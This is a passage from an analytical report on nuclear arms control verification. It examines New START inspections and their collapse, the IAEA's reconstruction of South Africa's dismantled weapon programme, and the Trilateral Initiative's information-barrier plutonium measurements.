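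The Russian escort then tells the leader how many deployed missiles are at the base. If fewer than half of the missiles based there are present, the team can choose another base or go home without using up an inspection. Otherwise Russia has 24 hours to take the team to the site. After a briefing of at most an hour, the team receives a list with the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The leader picks the missile to inspect only after the team has this list. Say the list shows four warheads on that missile.

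The inspectors use a satellite receiver to confirm that they are at the right silo and watch from within 50 metres as the door opens. The Russian crew removes the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and drives it to a building while the inspectors keep the vehicle in view. The inspectors have already searched the building for spare warheads, and they watch or seal every exit while the crew works on the front section in private. The crew takes off the nose cone and covers each reentry vehicle to hide its design.

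Each inspector may then look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. The covers may hide the objects' shapes but not their number, and the inspectors have already looked at the covers. Four covered cones would match the declaration, and Russia would have to explain a fifth.

Russia might answer that the fifth object is a decoy, which the treaty does not count. It must then satisfy the inspectors that the object is not nuclear, which it can do with a neutron detector. The team first measures the background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile, then takes two readings of the object from between seven centimetres and two metres away. If the average is at or below a threshold calculated from the background, the object is accepted as non-nuclear. Finally, the inspectors look round the building again for warheads outside the front section, and both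 sides record the results. Only the host may take photographs, at the inspectors' request.

### What the count proved

A correct count showed only that one missile carried the declared number of warheads on one day, but repeated sampling could expose cheating across the whole force. A country with 400 deployed missiles might, for example, secretly put an extra warhead on 40 of them. If inspectors used all ten Type One inspections at missile and submarine bases and chose missiles at random, they would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of inspecting at least one of the 40 within a year, and 88 per cent within two. The country would have run a high risk of exposure to gain 40 warheads, less than 3 per cent of the limit. Real inspections were less random, since a team had to choose a base first, but the host still could not know in advance which missile the team would open.

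Inspectors used the detector to confirm that an object was not nuclear, never to confirm that a covered cone contained a warhead. This hardly matters under a treaty that limits warhead numbers, because a country that passes off an empty cone as a warhead only uses up its own allowance. But under a disarmament agreement, a country could cheat by handing over a dummy and keeping the real warhead. The 328 inspections therefore offer less experience with authenticating warheads than one might expect from so many.

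The treaty also left most warheads uncounted. According to SIPRI estimates quoted by TASS, Russia had 4,309 warheads and the United States 3,700 in January 2025, against a limit of 1,550 each. The rest included shorter-range tactical weapons and warheads in storage. A country could comply by moving warheads from its missiles into storage, and crews could later put them back.

No one checked the dismantlement of warheads either, and New START contained no procedure for destroying them. In 2024 the United States removed six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles from the treaty's count by launching them, firing their motors on test stands or using the treaty's own procedures, but these steps disposed only of rockets.

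### How the inspections stopped

The two governments agreed in March 2020 to suspend inspections because of the pandemic. They continued to exchange data and notifications, and in 2021 they extended the treaty by the five years it allowed. The United States then tried to restart inspections, but in August 2022 Russia refused to accept an American team. Russia also called off a meeting of the consultative commission planned for that November, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

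Russia's Foreign Ministry blamed the failure to restart inspections on the sanctions that followed the invasion of Ukraine. According to TASS's summary, the ministry argued that flight bans, transit visas and blocked payments kept Russian inspectors from reaching the United States, so a restart would have given the Americans an advantage. The U.S. State Department (2023) replied that it had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022 and had repeatedly told Moscow so. It also said that Russia had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020.

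On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. He cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that before Russia would resume, he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks. Visas and flights may have been a real obstacle to inspections in 2022, but by 2023 solving those problems would not have brought the inspectors back.

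Russia stopped sending treaty data and notifications but said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its own data update in March 2023 and most other information from June, and it denied Russia inspections. The two sides still notified each other of missile launches and major exercises.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed "high confidence", even without inspections, that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The State Department could not certify that Russia was complying, though it did not find that Russia's breaches threatened U.S. national security.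 It also conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the warhead count.

Without inspectors, satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large build-up but not a discrepancy of a few dozen warheads. A discrepancy of that size would matter more if the arsenals were smaller.

### Expiry and the Shenzhen summit

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government gave no official reply. The offer covered only the limits, not inspections, so even if Trump had accepted, each side would have had to judge the other's compliance from its own intelligence.

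Americans were divided over whether to accept the extra year. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the US negotiators on New START, urged the Senate Armed Services Committee to accept it. She warned that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Tim Morrison, an official in Trump's first administration, opposed the idea because the treaty did not address several threats. In a letter to the Secretary of State, Mast (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly" violated New START while the treaty constrained the United States.

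New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump posted that day that he wanted experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the day before that an agreement was impossible without China. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports that China answered that its forces were "not at all on the same scale" and that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Russia wants any new treaty to take account of the British and French arsenals.

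Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that neither country was still bound by the limits. The foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, later said that Russia would continue to observe them if the United States did. A US assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, denied that the two countries had any informal understanding to do so, as Antiwar.com reported in *No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*. Each government can thus say that it is showing restraint without having to give the other any data to support the claim.

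Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way summit of the leaders with the largest nuclear arsenals. Xinhua published their joint statement as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of its four numbered paragraphs, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and no limits on weapons, and it doesn't provide for inspections, data exchange or other monitoring.

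Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The declaration also omits two ideas raised at the meeting. Xi had called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, and Trump had spoken of exploring arms reductions, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

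In December, Daryl Kimball found that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he calls the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" and compares it with a statement that the three countries made with Britain and France in 2022. The 2022 statement contained the same sentence on nuclear war and also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament. Kimball campaigns for arms control and wanted much more from Shenzhen, but the declaration's wording supports his reading.

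### Two governments or an agency

The record from 2011 to 2020 is a good argument for leaving inspection to the two countries concerned. Each side allowed the other's officers into its missile bases because it gained the same right in return. The rules on covers, distances and viewing times are the kind of detail that armed forces work out when they expect both to inspect and to be inspected. Both countries had experienced weapon specialists, and the NPT put no legal barrier between them.

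Confidentiality also helped, because it could make inspections acceptable to generals who feared embarrassment more than espionage. Inspectors could not make their findings public without the consent of both governments, even after they left the job.

But reciprocity also meant that when Russia withheld access and data, the United States withheld its own, and by June 2023 little of the system was left. Only the two governments could convene the commission, so Russia was able to block the emergency session that the United States requested in March 2023. There was no third party to rule on whether the suspension was lawful or to keep collecting declarations in the meantime.

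An international agency might have avoided part of this. Its inspectors would have come from many countries, so a ban on Russian aircraft or a delayed visa for a Russian officer would not have stopped them all. It could also have reported the refusal to every member state. But it could not have met Putin's conditions on Ukraine, and no agency can enter a missile base against the will of a nuclear-armed government. Iran, which has far less power to resist than Russia, has kept the IAEA out of the sites bombed in 2025. An agency would probably have preserved the staff, archive and procedures during the break but not prevented it.

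Other countries learned little from the inspections, even while they were running. New START let the two governments publish their totals in the three limited categories, but locations, site diagrams and the identification numbers of individual missiles stayed secret unless both agreed to release them. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted to know whether the two were honouring Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty received only those totals and the two governments' own assurances.

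The bilateral model also becomes cumbersome as more states join. Two countries need one set of mutual inspections. If each state inspected every other, the United States, Russia and China would need three sets, the five nuclear-weapon states would need ten, and all nine nuclear-armed states would need 36. Those 36 would include inspections between India and Pakistan and between Israel and North Korea.

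## South Africa's dismantled arsenal and the IAEA

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up, according to SIPRI (2020). The IAEA checked that it had done so, but South Africa had already taken the weapons apart in secret. When it disclosed them in March 1993, their uranium had been back in storage for about eighteen months, so the agency's inspectors had to reconstruct the arsenal from records, interviews, scrap and empty buildings.

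### Six weapons and an unfinished seventh

The programme began as research into nuclear explosions for mining, which a minister approved in March 1971. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister redirected the work towards a limited nuclear deterrent in 1974. Stumpf (1995), the South African nuclear official who chaired the dismantling committee, dates the official change to about 1977. This disagreement about intentions does not affect the number of weapons, and uranium accounts cannot settle it.

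All the weapons were gun-type devices, a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) made the HEU in a pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, and completed the first device in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, completed a second in December 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. It also had the HEU core and some other parts of a seventh. In the 1970s South Africa had sunk two shafts for underground tests at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert, but abandoned the site in August 1977 after the superpowers noticed the preparations and pressured the government.

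F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and asked almost immediately how to dismantle the arsenal. Stumpf explains that the military threat to South Africa had receded and that political reform at home had made joining the NPT worthwhile.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making nuclear weapons |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
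| July 1990 | Dismantling begins |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 6 September 1991 | The last HEU from the weapons returns from Armscor to the AEC |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa's safeguards agreement takes effect |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear material to the IAEA |
| November 1991 | IAEA inspections begin |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the weapons |
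| September 1993 | The IAEA reports its findings on the weapon programme |

On 17 March 1993, De Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March, the day before his speech.

### Checking the uranium before the disclosure

In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. South Africa then declared hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium but did not have to say what it had been for. Kelley, who later investigated the weapons for the IAEA, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that outside observers correctly concluded the uranium came from a weapon programme.

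The inspectors relied on a simple physical fact. Enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. It only separates the uranium into a part with more U-235 and a part with less. For any enrichment plant, therefore:

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses and material still in the equipment

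If a state hides some of its highly enriched uranium (HEU), the outputs it declares add up to less than the uranium fed into the plant. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" between the two at the pilot plant and at a larger plant that made fuel for power stations.

Poor measurement of the depleted uranium could explain the discrepancy. The pilot plant's managers had considered the material almost worthless and never measured it to safeguards standards. According to Stumpf, it filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more U-235 than the HEU did. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured share of U-235 changes the balance by 10 kilograms for every 100 tonnes of depleted uranium.

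The team therefore also checked whether the plants had run as South Africa claimed. South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records. When the team found these insufficient, South Africa added accounts, import figures and data on electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors spot-checked the data for consistency and studied the periods when output fluctuated. For example, a plant recorded as shut down should not have used as much electricity as a running one. The records were consistent with one another and with the declared output, and in September 1992 the agency reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

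The inspectors could reach that finding while knowing very little about the weapons. Acting on information it had received, the team had also asked to see Vastrap, where it found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide. Its hosts described the building as an air force store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed over one of the test shafts. If this was the same building, as seems likely, the inspectors came within metres of a test shaft without learning of it.

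### Reconstructing the weapon programme

Two members of the team were at the AEC when De Klerk made his announcement, and they visited some of the main weapon facilities the next day. The team returned three times between April and August 1993.

The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) had recorded the highly enriched uranium (HEU) it sent to Armscor, and Armscor had recorded the HEU it took out of the weapons. The IAEA team compared the two sets of records and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had returned to the AEC and was under safeguards when South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect.

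But such an audit cannot reveal HEU that nobody entered in the accounts, so the team estimated how much the pilot plant could have produced in its lifetime. It examined thousands of records of the plant's operation and shutdowns, and technical reports on chemical losses specific to its process. The estimate was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. Further work on the records, with explanations from AEC staff, also greatly reduced the discrepancy in the plant's U-235 balance.

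For the other weapon parts, the inspectors had brief handwritten lists of what workers had removed from the deliverable devices. They compared these lists with logbooks that recorded how Armscor had built each weapon, checked the identification numbers on the surviving parts, and found that everything matched. However, South Africa had kept no such lists for the first device, which it had built for a demonstration test, or for the experimental models. It also had no records of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments, and said this was because it had regarded them as ordinary metal.

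The team interviewed the programme's principal staff and visited the places they had worked, including Armscor's workshops and vaults, an explosives test site, and an abandoned coal mine that had temporarily housed the first device. South Africa granted every request, including requests to visit sites the team had identified itself. At one firing site, inspectors unexpectedly found traces of HEU. Kelley reports that they tracked the contamination to a workshop that had handled both natural uranium and HEU, so it had an innocent explanation.

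The IAEA and South Africa agreed that a shaft at Vastrap would count as useless once it was harder or more expensive to restore than to replace. Armscor filled the shafts with sand and cast plugs of reinforced concrete at several depths. Inspectors watched this work in late July 1993, but nobody from the agency had watched the weapons being dismantled. De Klerk had appointed a retired South African academic as independent auditor of the dismantling.

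### How complete was the account?

Neither IAEA report gives the size of the discrepancy in kilograms. In 1993 the agency said only that the remaining difference at the pilot plant was within the normal uncertainty of old operating records. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether that difference was smaller than the amount of HEU in a bomb. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved, but the team gave it lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

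In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), former IAEA official Olli Heinonen instead attributes the improved figures to the addition of HEU from the weapons that South Africa had not previously reported. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's own report, which found that the weapon HEU was already under safeguards in September 1991 and credited the improvement to a closer study of the records.

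The team found no sign of hidden material or surviving sensitive components, and judged its evidence "consistent with the declared scope" of the programme, but it never claimed to have proved that nothing was missing. The judgement is persuasive because electricity use, production records, transfer accounts, build logs and interviews all supported the same history, and a forger would have had to make all of them agree. But nearly all of this evidence came from South Africa itself, which had destroyed most of its classified documents. An American expert had briefed the team beforehand on the facilities and activities known to the United States.

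Later checks did not overturn the result. The IAEA stopped its special monitoring of former weapon facilities and equipment in 2004. It did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. South Africa was allowed to keep its HEU under safeguards. It still has some, largely left over from the weapon programme, according to Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

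### Treaty rights and an invitation

Under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA could inspect South Africa's nuclear material, and it had carried out more than 150 inspections by September 1993. But it had no general right to investigate weapons that no longer existed. Stumpf argues that the NPT applies only from the date a state joins, so South Africa was not obliged to reveal a programme it had already ended. Kelley agrees that South Africa had no duty to open the programme to inspectors.

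The IAEA needed De Klerk's invitation to get access to Armscor's workshops, the logbooks, the weapon engineers and the test shafts. Stumpf describes the policy as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". If the IAEA had suspected hidden nuclear material, it could have demanded a "special inspection" under the safeguards agreement, but it has hardly ever used this power. Stumpf thought such demands easily led to confrontation. The TPNW also allows states to disarm first and admit inspectors afterwards, as South Africa did.

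Because access was voluntary, South Africa could set limits. The inspectors could not ask about the military systems that would have delivered the weapons, or investigate foreign suppliers, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. Kelley considers both limits reasonable and says neither prevented the team from resolving the case. But protecting suppliers weakened one check. The pilot plant had used some imported natural uranium until 1979, and South Africa withheld the shipping documents in 1992, so the team had to rely on South Africa's own figures for that part of the feed.

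### What the case proves

South Africa's case is good evidence that the IAEA can verify the end of a small weapon programme when the host country wants verification to succeed. Kelley, an American weapon engineer on the IAEA's staff, estimates that investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, while work on the uranium took hundreds. He took part in the investigation he is assessing, but he acknowledges that verifying the development and destruction of actual weapons was beyond the agency's own capability, and that it was fortunate to have a vetted weapon engineer on staff.

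No inspector examined an intact warhead, so the IAEA never had to confirm that an object was a real weapon, follow it to where it would be dismantled, or measure a classified component. South Africa had already melted down the highly enriched uranium, so inspectors could measure it without learning the shape of a weapon part. In 1996, the IAEA took up the problem of measuring classified components with the United States and Russia.

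The accounting would also be much less reassuring for a large arsenal. A 1 per cent error in a 400-kilogram stock of HEU is 4 kilograms. The same error in the 500 tonnes that Russia agreed to dilute for American power stations would be 5 tonnes, enough for 200 weapons at 25 kilograms each.

Much of the practical experience has since disappeared. In 1993 the team recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining drawings, photographs and components that could reveal a weapon's design, and destroy the archive records after another three months. This was a sensible precaution against proliferation, but it removed evidence that later inspectors might have wanted to re-examine. Kelley says that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa, and that it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. His first lesson for future inspectors is to analyse evidence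 thoroughly before anyone destroys it.

### Iraq and the post-Soviet states

In Iraq, the IAEA worked without the host's cooperation. Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding a nuclear weapon programme, though it had not yet built a weapon. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors access to any site and any person. Iraq's first declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned none of the secret work. In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings for documents, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days before letting them leave with the papers. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. The Security Council can thus mandate inspections without a state's invitation, but Iraq accepted them only after losing a war. The Council could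 not impose the same terms on any of the five nuclear-weapon states, since each can veto its resolutions.

Kerr (2019), in *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States*, also counts Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan among the states that gave up nuclear weapons. These three had inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and transferred them to Russia. Kelley notes that there was no systematic international verification of this disarmament. All three joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA then applied safeguards to their nuclear activities, but it had no right to follow the warheads into Russia, a nuclear-weapon state. The United States removed about 600 kilograms of HEU from Kazakhstan in 1994, but did so in a covert operation of its own, Project Sapphire.

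## The Trilateral Initiative and its unused IAEA role

Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium from American and Russian weapon programmes. Their engineers built a measuring system and their lawyers drafted an agreement, but neither country signed one, and the IAEA never inspected any material under the initiative.

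The project grew out of offers by both presidents. In April 1996 Boris Yeltsin told a summit in Moscow that Russia was building a storage facility at its Mayak complex for about 40 per cent of its weapon-grade plutonium and planned to put it under IAEA safeguards. Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the Initiative throughout its six years, quotes the speech in *Potential roles for the IAEA in a warhead dismantlement and fissile materials transparency regime*. The three parties kept their working papers confidential, so much of what outsiders know comes from him.

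### Why ordinary safeguards would not do

In the early 1990s the United States offered the IAEA ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium for inspection under its voluntary offer agreement, but it could withdraw the material at any time. The IAEA inspected under such agreements only when it had money to spare, which was rare, according to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), a history by the British verification institute VERTIC.

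Secrecy was a harder problem because much of the surplus material was still in classified forms, such as intact plutonium cores. Ordinary safeguards depend on full declarations and unrestricted measurements, but neither government could declare the properties of a weapon core without breaking its own laws and Article I of the NPT. The two governments could have melted the cores down first, as South Africa did with its uranium, but Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, warned that with stocks this large, inspections might not begin for decades.

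Ordinary safeguards also aim to stop a state from acquiring even one nuclear weapon, whereas the United States and Russia each had thousands. The Initiative's joint working group therefore used a rougher standard, which Shea calls "the 1 percent solution" in *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008). The group assumed that a country taking back about 1 per cent of the monitored stock might be making a strategic change. It never formally adopted the figure but used it to decide how many items inspectors should check.

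Suppose a store holds 34 tonnes of plutonium in 8,500 containers of 4 kilograms each. If cores were missing from 1 per cent of the containers, or 85, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of the 85. For the same chance of finding a single missing core, they would have to check 8,075. The looser 1 per cent standard made the job manageable, but if a country took back only two cores, a sample of 300 would have about a 7 per cent chance of including either of their containers.

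The parties also had to decide where in the dismantling process the IAEA should start. The options ranged from a cautious one, in which it accepted only material that was no longer classified, to an ambitious one, in which it watched crews take warheads off missiles. The parties agreed that the IAEA would accept classified material without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. Confirming that an object was a warhead or a particular warhead part would have raised much greater security concerns and required trusted templates of real weapons.

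This choice meant that the IAEA could have confirmed that weapon-grade plutonium had entered a store and stayed there, but not that anyone had dismantled a warhead. Monitoring would still have been useful for disarmament, because plutonium that stays in a store cannot go into a new weapon, wherever it came from.

### Three questions for a sealed container

The working group first looked for a way to measure the material freely without learning anything secret, and found none. It then turned to attribute measurement behind an information barrier. The host puts a sealed container into a shielded box, and the equipment inside answers three questions with a green or red light:

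- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (a ratio of 240 to 239 of 0.1 or less)?
- Is the mass above the minimum agreed for that facility?

The second question is whether the plutonium is weapon-grade or the kind that accumulates in power reactor fuel, which contains much more plutonium-240. A gamma-ray detector is enough to answer the first two questions, because each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. The box also needs a neutron counter to measure the mass. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons in bursts, so the number of neutrons that arrive together indicates how much plutonium-240 there is. Dividing this amount by plutonium-240's share of the plutonium gives the total mass.

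The parties published no minimum mass, so this example assumes a minimum of 3 kilograms for the facility and uses invented readings. The gamma detector measures 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240 in a container, ignoring the minor isotopes. The ratio is 6/94, or 0.064, which is below 0.1. The neutron counter measures 240 grams of plutonium-240, so the total plutonium mass is 240/0.06 = 4,000 grams. All three lights turn green. The inspector learns that the container holds more than 3 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, but not the exact mass.

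Reactor plutonium with 30 per cent plutonium-240 would have a ratio of 0.43 and get a red light for the second question, whatever its mass. Two kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium would get a red light only for mass.

### How a host could cheat

The mass test would let an owner hold material back. In the example, the owner could remove almost a kilogram of plutonium from each 4-kilogram core and still get a green light. Over 8,500 containers, that would add up to nearly 8.5 tonnes. Raising the minimum to 3.9 kilograms would prevent most of this, but a green light would then reveal almost exactly how much plutonium the core contained.

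The owner could also submit weapon-grade plutonium that had never been in a warhead and keep the warhead. The test cannot detect this, though the owner would still have to give up the same amount of plutonium. The owner could instead swap the contents after the measurement, but seals and cameras are meant to prevent that.

The most serious risk is that the host could rig the equipment. Field Test 34, an American exercise in 1967, had shown how easily a host could fool inspectors (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*, 2012). The organizers presented 72 objects for dismantling, 32 of them fakes. Inspectors with the least access judged fewer than half correctly, while those with the most access got about 80 per cent right. The organizers also cheated in 80 measurements of the plutonium and uranium recovered from the objects, and the inspectors caught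 at most three. The test report concluded that inspectors needed a high level of access to be highly certain. An information barrier is meant to remove the need for that access, but it requires inspectors to trust equipment whose readings they can't see.

### How each side would come to trust the box

The host has to certify that the box cannot leak secrets, and the IAEA has to authenticate the box, which means making sure the lights match what is in the container.

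To protect the host, designers put the detectors and the computer that compares readings with thresholds inside the barrier, and leave only the display, controls and power supply outside. Anderson and colleagues reproduce an American design from 2000 in which a metal casing blocks stray electronic signals and an optical fibre, or a similar one-way link, carries results out. A "security watchdog" reacts if someone opens the casing.

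The inspectors would test the box with reference samples of plutonium, some made to pass and others to fail, which would expose a box that always shows green. American scientists did something similar when they demonstrated a measuring system to a Russian delegation. They measured a weapon component with the barrier on. They then measured a plutonium oxide sample that the Russians had chosen, again with the barrier on, to show that the answer was consistent. Finally, they showed that the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

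But reference samples cannot rule out a hidden switch that the host uses only when a real container goes in. To look for one, the inspectors would have to take the equipment apart. If the IAEA built the equipment, each state would want to examine it first, which might take 18 months. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) adds that a state might then reject it without giving a reason, or refuse to return it. Cliff and colleagues describe the working group's preferred alternative, in which the states would build several copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and would seal the rest. The agency would catch a host that rigged every copy, and a host that rigged only some could not know whether the agency would pick one of them.

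The working group agreed that all three parties should help design, build and test the equipment, an approach that Britain and Norway later tried with a detector of their own. But in 2001 Shea still called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task", and the parties had not solved it when the Initiative ended a year later.

### What the three parties completed

Langner (2001) reports that American scientists demonstrated a first prototype with an information barrier at Los Alamos in June 1999. The parties then designed a system called the AVNG for plutonium in classified forms. American and Russian laboratories kept working on it after 2002. They demonstrated it in 2009 and were still testing it in 2010, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, according to Mayhew. The IAEA would still have to authenticate the AVNG before using it.

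The working group also planned how to follow plutonium through the plant that would convert it to an unclassified form. Inspectors would treat the whole building much as they treated the box. They would monitor its perimeter, check the sealed containers going in, and measure everything that came out by ordinary safeguards methods. Once a year they would enter under managed access to check that no warhead parts had accumulated inside. The group thought this would work only if the states built the plants to designs that all the parties had agreed on, but they never discussed such designs.

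The legal work was further along. By late 2001 the parties had reached the ninth draft of a model verification agreement, based on the standard safeguards agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states. Each state would decide what material to submit and when. Once it had submitted material, inspections would be compulsory and it could not take the material back for weapons. The state could substitute an equal amount of material with the same isotopic content, or export material to a country where the IAEA would safeguard it. Otherwise, monitoring would end only once the owner had used the material up or diluted it until it was unusable for nuclear purposes.

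Shea explains that the agency wanted a new kind of agreement because attaching protocols to the voluntary offer agreements would have contradicted those agreements and might have looked like special treatment for nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA did not need a new mandate, because its statute already lets it apply safeguards to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement if the parties ask, though its Board of Governors would have had to approve each agreement. By 2002 the parties had largely agreed how inspections would begin at Mayak and at a plutonium store at the Savannah River site in South Carolina.

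### What the parties had not settled

The Initiative was a feasibility study, so it never set an amount of material that the United States or Russia had to submit. It was meant to cover uranium as well as plutonium, but the parties developed the attribute test only for plutonium. Cliff and colleagues report that the United States wanted Russia to submit about the same amount of plutonium as it did, in about the same forms. But the Americans planned to submit whole cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Every Russian ball would have failed the mass test with the invented 3-kilogram minimum.

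How long monitoring should last depended on what counted as irreversible. The parties agreed that inspections could stop once material was "practically irrecoverable", but not on what made it so. The same dispute came up in talks on disposing of the plutonium. One proposal was to seal it in glass with highly radioactive waste. Russian experts thought a state could undo this too easily. The Americans thought the radiation would be a sufficient deterrent, especially since the United States had other plutonium in storage that would be much easier to use.

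The parties had also not agreed on who would pay. In 1999 the IAEA's Director General set out five funding options, ranging from voluntary contributions to several ways of sharing the cost among all member states. An unofficial estimate of the cost was $10 million a year, but the parties never agreed on an official one. At that rate, twenty years of inspections would have cost $200 million, which is small compared with the $8.6 billion the two countries then expected to spend disposing of their plutonium. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to have stopped the project.

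The parties also had not decided how to resolve a red light or how to treat the other containers in the meantime. A red light could mean that the owner had cheated, that a detector was faulty or that someone had brought the wrong container. Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors would look at the readings to find out which, but here the readings were secret.

### Why the work ended

In September 2002 the American and Russian governments declared the study complete and told their experts to begin discussing further cooperation "without delay". In its final report, the working group recommended "successful completion of the original task" and found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying the material. That finding was generous, because authentication was still unresolved. According to Cliff and colleagues, a half-hearted attempt to revive the technical work in 2003 failed.

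Shea accepts that the system was legally ready for use, but blames the new governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin for stopping it. The 2000 NPT review conference had called for completing and implementing the Initiative as part of its thirteen steps, but the Bush administration then announced that it did not support those steps. Shea also thinks the 2000 plutonium disposition agreement drew political attention away from the Initiative. Turnover among officials had already been a problem. Those in charge during the first five years included four US energy secretaries and three Russian atomic energy ministers.

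Cliff and colleagues also report that Mikhail Ryzhov, Russia's representative on the IAEA board, asked his government for permission to negotiate an actual agreement with the agency and did not get it. Mayhew emphasizes bad timing and thinks the parties could have solved the problems of authentication, cost and irreversibility with more time. He also points out that a feasibility study was easy to abandon.

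These accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance, and Mayhew's last point helps to reconcile them. Neither country had promised to submit any plutonium, so a government that lost interest could announce that the study had succeeded, without breaking an agreement or rejecting the IAEA's role. The later tests of the AVNG suggest that the measuring technique was not the main obstacle, though they are not conclusive without authentication by the IAEA.

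Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-weapon states. The equipment would need more revision than the agreement's text. Mayhew notes that the designers worked before cyberattacks became a major security concern. A modern version of the equipment would probably have to stay off the internet entirely, and any sign of tampering could cast doubt on its measurements of every container.

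### The plutonium disposition agreement

Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon plutonium, mostly by turning it into reactor fuel. At 4 kilograms per weapon, the combined 68 tonnes is enough for 17,000 weapons. In 2001 Shea expected the work to take about twenty years, after a long period of storage. He also expected most of this plutonium to come under IAEA verification through the Trilateral Initiative.

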